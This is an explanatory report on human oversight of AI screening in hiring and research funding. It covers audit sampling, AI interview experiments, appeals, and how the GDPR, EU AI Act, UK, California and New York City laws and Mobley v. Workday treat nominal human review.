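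The sample size depends on how precise the answer needs to be:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

Here *p* is a rough guess at the share of rejected cases that should have passed, and 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error. In the running example, 112 of the 800 rejected applicants are qualified, so *p* is 0.14. For a margin of five percentage points,

*n* = 3.84 × 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 0.0025 = 185

The employer would expect to find about 26 qualified people in the sample. It could then estimate that between about 70 and 150 of every 800 people the cut-off rejects are qualified. With a margin of ten points, the employer would need to sample only 46 people, but the estimate would range from about 30 to 190.

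Interviewing 185 extra people for 45 minutes each takes about 139 hours, which is too much for one vacancy. An employer that hires often could instead interview 20 rejected applicants for each of ten similar vacancies, which takes 15 hours per vacancy. This needn't delay anyone if the extra interviews run alongside the others. But if the 20 replace the lowest scorers above the cut-off in the interviews, the employer loses three or four qualified people each time.

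Detecting rare mistakes takes larger samples. If the "la Caixa" Foundation sent 15 rejected proposals to peer review each year, it would add 45 full reviews a year and have results for 75 proposals after five years. Even if none of the 75 won a grant, the true share of rejected proposals that deserved one could be as high as 4%.

A trial before launch can provide similar information without rejecting anyone, as the foundation's did in 2022. UKRI, the British government's main research funder, plans to start by comparing what AI would have concluded about past applications with UKRI's actual decisions. That approach is quick and safe, but it treats the old decisions as correct, and it can't show how the system performs once applicants start tailoring their writing to it.

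### Reasons for agreeing

Reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation worried that knowing the software had flagged most of the proposals they saw prejudiced them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers in systems like this also face pressure to agree with the software, because agreeing saves them from having to justify a different view.

The foundation tries to make it easy to rescue a flagged proposal. It tells reviewers that sending a weak proposal to peer review does much less harm than losing a good one, so a reasonable doubt is enough to rescue it. It decided against hiding the flags, because reviewers would then have to assess every proposal in full. A compromise would be to mix in more unflagged proposals, of which the trial included 13. If half the proposals had been unflagged in 2025, reviewers couldn't have assumed that any given one was weak, but the number of checks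 would have doubled to 488.

Organisations can also require a reason for every decision, including decisions to agree with the software. If reviewers have to explain only the decisions they overrule, and each explanation takes three minutes, a reviewer with 100 files can save up to five hours by agreeing with everything. Requiring a sentence either way removes most of this incentive. In the running example, reasons for all 800 rejections would take about 13 hours at one minute each. The "la Caixa" Foundation asks the peer reviewers in its healthcare competition for a written reason on every criterion, whether the mark is high or low.

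The reason should refer to something specific in the file, such as the date an applicant's last clinical post ended, so somebody else can check it. Even then, software might have written the reason. The Croatian complaints committee found grounds to suspect that reviewers had used AI to write their assessments, and a reason produced that way is no evidence that anyone read the application.

Someone also has to read the reviewers' reasons together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who correct individual outputs and people who monitor results over days or weeks and can change the system. An analyst who sees in the log that reviewers rescued 40 applicants with foreign degrees can have the developers fix the fault that screened them out.

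### Appeals that add information

An applicant often knows why a score is wrong when no reviewer could. She may know, for example, that her transcript lists an honours grade or that illness caused a gap in her career. An appeal lets her supply such facts, so it can correct mistakes that two careful readers of the same file would both make.

An appeal that only asks someone to reread the file is less useful, especially if the new reader knows the earlier decision. Applicants need to see what the software recorded about them to challenge a mistake. The medical students whose grades Cortex misread could not see this. An employer could send each rejected applicant the qualifications and dates its software extracted and allow a week for corrections.

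Appeals can correct only the rejections that people contest. Suppose that 10% of the 800 rejected applicants appeal, and that qualified applicants appeal as often as the others. Reviewers would get 80 appeals, about 11 of them from qualified people, and would need 20 hours to review them at 15 minutes each. Even if they decided every appeal correctly, about 101 of the 112 qualified applicants who were rejected would stay rejected. The number of appeals is a poor guide to how many rejections were wrong, as with Cigna's denials, but several similar complaints can reveal a faulty rule, as they did in Croatia.

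In 2024, applicants whom the "la Caixa" Foundation rejected before peer review had no way to appeal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues called this their main concern and recommended creating an appeals process, partly because the reviewers' check is superficial. According to *Funding by Algorithm*, applicants can opt out of the AI screening, but they must decide before knowing whether it will reject them.

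Timing makes appeals difficult to add. Peer review starts soon after the eligibility checks end, so a two-week window for appeals would either delay the review for everyone or leave successful appellants with less time. An employer may have filled the job before an appeal is decided. The foundation could still help someone who wins a late appeal by lifting the ban on leading a proposal the following year.

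## What happened when employers used AI interviews as one input?

An interview, unlike an appeal, lets an applicant supply missing facts before anyone rejects her. Employers usually interview only a few applicants because recruiters' time is expensive, and AI interviewers remove much of that expense. In several recent experiments, AI interviewed applicants for real jobs, and recruiters then decided who advanced.

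### Choosing finalists with and without an AI interview

In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues tested software from micro1, a company that vets job candidates for employers. Two of the authors are affiliated with micro1. An applicant talks to the software on video for 30 to 40 minutes and, for technical jobs, does a short coding task. The software then rates each skill the job requires as "not familiar", junior, mid-level or senior. Recruiters get a report with these ratings, the video and the transcript.

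The first version of the paper described one experiment, with applicants for a junior front-end engineering job, which involves building the visible part of websites. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 applicants to an AI-interview track and 8,957 to a résumé track. In the résumé track, recruiters chose 35 finalists using the résumés and a keyword-based score. In the AI track, recruiters chose 35 finalists using the same information plus the AI reports. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without seeing the AI reports or knowing which track anyone came from.

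Nineteen finalists from the AI track passed, compared with 12 from the résumé track, so the widely quoted rise from 34% to 54% reflects a difference of seven people.

The tracks differed in more than the information recruiters had. Only a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview finished it, and recruiters ignored the rest, so the AI track may have favoured people who were keener to find a job. It also started with nearly three times as many applicants, which makes it easier to find 35 good ones. Aka and colleagues estimate by simulation that the larger pool could account for at most 4.5 points of the gap.

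A revised version of the paper adds an experiment without these problems. It covered 1,108 applicants for four kinds of junior technical job, all of whom had already finished the AI interview. The researchers randomly split them into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw the AI reports, and recruiters for the other saw only résumés. A hiring manager again judged the finalists blind.

| | Front-end experiment | Four-job experiment |
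|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 34,493 | 1,108 |
| Finalists | 70 | 140 |
| Passed, chosen from résumés | 34% | 29% |
| Passed, chosen with AI reports | 54% | 46% |
| Difference in points (95% margin of error) | 20 (−3 to 43) | 17.5 (1 to 34) |

These figures count finalists as failures if they didn't turn up. In the four-job experiment, 32 of the 140 finalists didn't. Excluding all no-shows raises the differences to 25 and 20 points.

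Aka and colleagues also give estimates of 26 to 32 points that adjust for the finalists' résumé scores and other characteristics. But the recruiters who saw AI reports deliberately chose people with weaker résumés, so the adjustment removes part of the reports' effect. The unadjusted figures are a better guide to what an employer would gain.

### The interview or the AI's ratings?

Recruiters in the résumé groups had no interview to read, so much of the gain may come from having more information. The résumés were also poor evidence. In the front-end experiment, 21% of those who finished the interview had listed at least one required skill on which they couldn't answer a single question correctly, and 7.5% had done so for all three required skills. An outside developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the software on 96% of the individual skills. The résumé score also did little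 to distinguish among the top applicants, because one applicant in eight had the maximum score.

The AI's ratings seem to have mattered too. In the four-job experiment, the software had rated 62% of the finalists chosen with AI reports as at least mid-level on all three technical skills, compared with 32% of those chosen from résumés. These shares leave out the few finalists with top résumé scores. Finalists with such ratings passed about 54% of the time in both groups, though recruiters in the résumé group never saw the ratings.

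This allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from choosing more people with good ratings:

gain from ratings = 30 points × (54% − pass rate of the other finalists)

In the résumé group, the other finalists must have passed about 17% of the time if no-shows count as failures, or 30% if they don't. Ratings would then account for about 11 of the 17.5 points of improvement in the first case and 7 of the 20 in the second, or between a third and two-thirds. The rest could come from what recruiters noticed in the videos and transcripts, or from chance, since the samples are small.

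Aka and colleagues also tested the ratings without a recruiter's judgement in between. Using micro1's records of 4,372 candidates who had both an AI interview and a final human one, they built a model to predict who passed. With only the résumé score and basic facts such as the type of job, the model ranked a candidate who passed above one who failed 80% of the time. Adding the AI's ratings raised this to 86%. For junior jobs, the ratings raised the figure from 62% to 79%, presumably because junior applicants' résumés contain less information.

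That model combines its inputs mechanically, so an employer might get much of the benefit by adding the ratings to a formula. But the test covers only candidates whom recruiters had already put forward, and some hiring managers may have heard what was in the AI report.

No group of applicants had a first interview with a person or took an ordinary coding test, so the experiments can't show that an AI interview is better than other ways of checking skills. Their main outcome was also another interview, and someone who speaks fluently about code may do well in both interviews but still write poor code. Aka and colleagues didn't follow anyone's performance at work.

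Applicants spent a lot of time providing the extra information. By the paper's estimate, they talked to the software for 4,170 hours in the front-end experiment, or about 53 hours for each hour it saved recruiters.

### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, compared AI interviews with human ones at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for other companies. PSG received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applications to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

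The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and reasoning. The AI only collected information. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, rated the interview from 1 to 3 and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
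|---|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Most of PSG's own recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews, and only 15% had expected it to lead to more offers.

PSG had a steady supply of vacancies, so recruiters could make an offer to anyone they thought good enough. They don't seem to have lowered that standard after AI interviews. If they had, the people they hired should have left sooner, but about 82% of those who started were still there after a month in both groups. (Chicago Booth's magazine article *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.) Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a newer version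 of the paper, also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The AI was more thorough than the recruiters. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Recruiters more often ended a conversation early, for example because the applicant lived too far away. They gave AI-led interviews higher marks than their own, but when deciding, they relied less on those marks and more on the language test.

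The experiment also changed whether recruiters judged their own interviews. Those in the human group did, while those in the AI group judged conversations they had taken no part in. Never having spoken to the applicant may in itself make a recruiter's decision better or worse. Another group, in which one recruiter interviewed and a different one decided, would have separated this effect from that of using an AI interviewer.

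When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person. PSG's procedure may have raised the 78% figure, because the AI phoned applicants who hadn't replied in time, explained how it worked and then asked which they preferred.

Applicants were about equally willing to recommend the company whether an AI or a person interviewed them, although they found the AI less natural. Among applicants the AI interviewed, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those a person interviewed. These answers come from the 14% of invited applicants who completed the survey, so people with strong feelings may be over-represented.

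About 5% of interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical faults. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG.

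### Gender balance at Jobindex

Recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex don't use AI interviews, but they can use a matching model's list alongside their own searches. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 jobs that recruiters worked on between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex. They compared the gender balance of the people whom recruiters contacted with that of the model's list:

ratio = share of available women contacted ÷ share of available men contacted

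A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter. Kaya and Bogers assumed that the model alone would contact its top candidates for each job, as many as the recruiter had contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the model's list | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list | 37,070 | 0.85 |

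Unlike the participants in the University of Washington experiment, recruiters who looked at the list didn't simply copy its bias. The ratio was 0.79 for the people they contacted from the list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards in their own searches. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model do better together than either does alone.

The evidence for the last step, from 0.81 to 0.85, is weak because nobody randomised the jobs. Recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the list, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill. If they tended to look when the job was in a field with more suitable women, the ratio would be higher whatever the list contained.

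The model's lists suggest that this happened. It produced 100 names for every job, whether or not recruiters looked at them. The lists had a ratio of 0.66 for the jobs where recruiters looked and 0.64 for all jobs, which implies about 0.61 for the jobs where they didn't. Recruiters reading the list can't have caused this 0.05 difference, which is at least as large as the 0.04 difference between the two groups of recruiters. Counting only the model's top candidates gives a difference of about 0.03. Looking at the list may therefore have had little or no effect on the balance of the people recruiters contacted.

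The ratio is also a poor measure of error. It compares the women and men contacted with everyone whose CV was available, whatever their qualifications, so even a fair search for electricians would reach few women. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired. Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names, although the trends were the same among people who had stated it.

Seeing an AI score can make human assessments more balanced. In a field experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when they saw the applicants' AI scores.

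### Would a cut-off on the AI's ratings do as well?

None of these experiments compared recruiters who used a score with a hard cut-off on the same score. The front-end experiment came closest. Its software gave a "pass" label to applicants who met a list of fixed requirements, including at least mid-level ratings on every required skill, two years' experience and a score of 70% on checks for cheating. Only 287 people got the label. Recruiters could ignore it, but they concentrated on people who had it.

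Fixed cut-offs therefore eliminated most of the 25,536 applicants, even though the label was officially only advice. Recruiters then chose the 35 finalists from roughly 287 people. Nobody interviewed the 35 highest-rated applicants to compare them with the recruiters' choices. The evidence from managers who overruled a job test at 15 firms is a reason not to assume that the recruiters helped.

An employer could settle this by adding a third set of finalists chosen by the ratings alone. The employer would need far more than 35 people in each set. If the true pass rates were 54% in one set and 64% in the other, it would have to interview about 375 people from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

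### What happened to the people who were rejected?

A pass rate among finalists doesn't show how many good applicants the process missed. Each track of the front-end experiment had 35 places, so seven more passes meant seven fewer good applicants missed. But nobody knows how many of the other 34,423 applicants would also have passed.

The best available evidence comes from LinkedIn, where Aka and colleagues looked up 3,641 applicants five months later, mostly those with high résumé scores. Of the people who had finished the AI interview and failed it, 21% had listed a new job, compared with 16% of those who hadn't finished it. So at least some employers wanted people who had failed the AI interview. But those jobs may have been quite different from the one they had applied for, and being hired is only weak evidence that someone does the job well.

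PSG also used a hard cut-off before its interviews. Its software gave online applicants an "engagement score" based on how much detail they provided, and rejected those who scored below a fixed line. Some of them might have interviewed well. The randomised comparison began after this stage, so it can't show how many good applicants the cut-off rejected.

### Preparing for the interview with AI

PSG's applicants had experience with human recruiters but not with AI voice agents. As AI interviews become common, applicants can practise with a chatbot that asks similar questions, or have one suggest answers during the call. Neither experiment measured how much this would change the results.

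If preparation raised everyone's rating by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but more people would clear a fixed requirement such as "mid-level". Unequal preparation would do more harm. Take a score with a validity of 0.5, as in the running example, and suppose that preparation adds differences between applicants three-quarters as large as the original spread and unrelated to how well they would do the job. The validity falls to

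0.5 ÷ √(1 + 0.75²) = 0.40

and the number of qualified applicants who go on falls from about 88 to 76.

Recruiters who read the transcripts might not notice that an applicant's answers came from a chatbot. In Jabarian and Henkel's human-led interviews, applicants with a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences were more likely to get an offer, and a chatbot can supply both. Answers to follow-up questions about an applicant's own work are harder to rehearse. An employer could also repeat the comparison every few months by hiding the AI reports from recruiters for a random half of the applicants and checking whether finalists from the other half still pass more often.

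## What does the law count as human review?

A recruiter made the final decision in each of those hiring experiments, but a recruiter who only confirms a score may not legally count as having decided anything. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", which brings extra duties, and is also a legal duty in its own right. An organisation can therefore avoid some duties by adding a reviewer, and how much that reviewer must do varies from one law to another.

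### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

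Read literally, Article 22 doesn't apply to a decision if there is any person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected one version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. If that were right, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because lenders generally don't have the details.

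The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score also had a significant effect. The court worried that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

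Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depends on this factual finding about lenders. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the same score could count as a decision when one bank uses it and as advice when another does.

The finding would be less informative in hiring. A bank that lends to most people but refuses nearly everyone with a low score is evidently relying on the score, whereas an employer with 1,000 applicants for one job rejects almost everyone whatever their score. Comparing the pass rates of high and low scorers is more useful. In the running example, the hard cut-off passes 40% of applicants in the top half of the scores and none in the bottom half. A recruiter who never saw the scores but judged quality perfectly would pass about 31% of the top half and 9% of the bottom half, because the score partly predicts quality. Results alone may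 therefore not show whether anyone read the files.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties don't depend on who makes the final decision, so an employer can't escape them by having someone sign off the results. The Act classifies software as high-risk based on its intended use, and the listed uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Developers can claim an exemption for minor tasks such as preparatory work, but not for systems that profile people, which generally includes software that scores applicants on their personal data.

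Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse that output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For uses such as hiring, EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

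Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice despite a warning, which suggests that awareness is a weak protection. Neither article expressly requires employers to measure how often overseers catch mistakes or to have someone read each rejected application. A well-trained supervisor could perhaps satisfy both articles while the software rejected thousands of people, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those rejections.

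### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling. The change took effect on 5 February 2026. It replaced a general ban with a more permissive system of safeguards (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

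A British employer can therefore use a hard cut-off more freely than before. It must tell applicants about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, though it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify. It applies a looser test to the intelligence services, under which a decision is not entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. A reviewer who had this opportunity and never used it would seem to satisfy that test, but would probably fail the one that applies to employers.

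Many employers may already be failing to meet the legal standard for human review. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions. Many had described their tools as only supporting human decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

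Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) says these employers can either admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards, or give a person a genuine role in the decision on every candidate. Technology's Legal Edge expects many to choose the first option because the second is often impractical with large numbers of applicants. At five minutes per file, reading all 1,000 applications in the running example would take 83 hours.

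The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will feed into a statutory code of practice. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO appears not to have issued a final version yet. The ICO acknowledges in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### California and New York City

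California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions, which include notice and access rights.

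Under this definition, a token reviewer doesn't count, but this gives an employer a reason to hire a real one to avoid the duties altogether. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. California's separate employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, cover systems that only facilitate a person's decision, so those rules still apply to an employer with a careful reviewer.

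New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. Employers that use such a tool must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates.

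An employer might avoid the second of these on paper. Suppose it gives the score a weight of 40% and a recruiter's mark 60%, but the recruiter gives everyone 60 out of 100. An applicant who scores 80 then totals 68, and one who scores 50 totals 56. The recruiter's mark has the larger weight, but the ranking depends entirely on the score. To notice this, an investigator would have to check how much the recruiter's marks vary.

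| Law | What brings the duties into play | Could a nominal reviewer avoid them? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision, which can include a score that others draw on strongly | Possibly, on a literal reading |
| EU AI Act | The software's intended use | No |
| UK, most organisations | No meaningful human involvement | No, if the test is applied properly |
| UK, intelligence services | No opportunity for a person to affect the decision | Probably |
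| California, privacy rules | No informed reviewer with authority | No, but a real reviewer could |
| New York City | The score decides alone, outweighs each other factor or overrules them | Possibly |

### Who rejects applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*?

Under American discrimination law, a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if a person makes the final decision. In his case against Workday, Derek Mobley alleges that its software discriminates by race, age and disability. According to the federal court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), he says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 without getting any of them. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say employers rejected nearly all of the hundreds of applications they submitted. Each reports at least one automated rejection for a job whose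 requirements they met.

Workday told the court that it does not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' chances of success in a job. It says customers can turn off or ignore its AI features. But it also described a tool that compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The complaint quotes a Workday web page about "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

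On 16 May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, so other applicants can receive notice of the case and join it. The court reasoned that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically, so a "low" rating might count as a refusal to recommend. But if the software only applied criteria that an employer had chosen, Workday would be no more responsible than a company that makes spreadsheet software.

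The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI assessed but did not recommend, if the result either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. It may therefore include people whose recruiters never looked at the result. Workday says employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in this period, though the court noted that the definition excludes many of them. The plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations at this stage, and Workday can later ask the court to break up the collective.

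HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed little. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that on 22 June the judge allowed California discrimination claims to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from the state. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July that she also refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age law.

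None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates or how much it influences rejections. Workday's records could help measure that influence, because the company can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with their consent, what rating an applicant received. If employers rejected "low"-rated applicants no more often than they had rejected similar applicants before turning the tool on, the rating probably had little influence.

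### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Closing the loopholes that allow nominal review would not make genuine review effective. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches rely on people to do things they mostly cannot, such as recognise when an algorithm is wrong and weigh its advice properly against other facts.

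Green cites experiments on over-reliance, as well as police in London who judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The court let judges consider the score at sentencing, which only makes sense if it can change a sentence, but upheld one sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it anyway.

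Green also objects that oversight rules make bad software look safe and shift blame to junior staff. Detroit police, for example, arrested a man because of a plainly wrong face recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the police leadership and the companies that supplied the system were mainly responsible.

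Green proposes that a government agency publish its evidence before it adopts an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm.

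The research on overrides and automation bias mostly supports his diagnosis, though he acknowledges that the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many errors. His demand for evidence is also practical. Suppose a regulator required reviewers to catch at least half of the score's wrong rejections. An agency whose reviewers caught 60 out of 100 planted errors would just meet the standard, because the margin of error is about ten percentage points and the true rate could be as low as 50%.

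The proposal is less convincing in how it treats existing practice. Green would keep decisions human by default when evidence for a combined process is missing, but many human processes have never passed such a test either. Under this rule, the Pennsylvania parole interviewers, whose ratings barely predicted who would fail, could have kept rating people while officials studied a better formula. Green answers that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, but an agency under no pressure to change may well keep it. A fairer rule would require testing the current process alongside the proposed one.

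### Reasons to keep a person involved anyway

Some arguments for human review don't depend on accuracy. Green himself cites the view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, and research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. He also raises due process, since people can't challenge a decision unless they are told about it and can inspect its basis. The woman in the SCHUFA case couldn't tell whether her score was wrong because nobody would show her how it had been calculated, and a more accurate score would not have solved that problem.

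This is a good argument for giving people reasons and someone to answer their objections, but it doesn't require a recruiter to review every score before rejecting anyone. An appeal that lets applicants supply missing facts could be enough. Green warns that a right to human intervention helps only those who know about it and have the means to use it, so employers would have to explain the right in the rejection.

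The manager who chose the software and the cut-off should be accountable for the rejections, rather than the recruiter who confirms them. A recruiter who confirms 800 rejections can explain little about them if she made neither choice. The manager can explain why rejecting some suitable candidates seemed acceptable, and can change the system if that explanation is poor.
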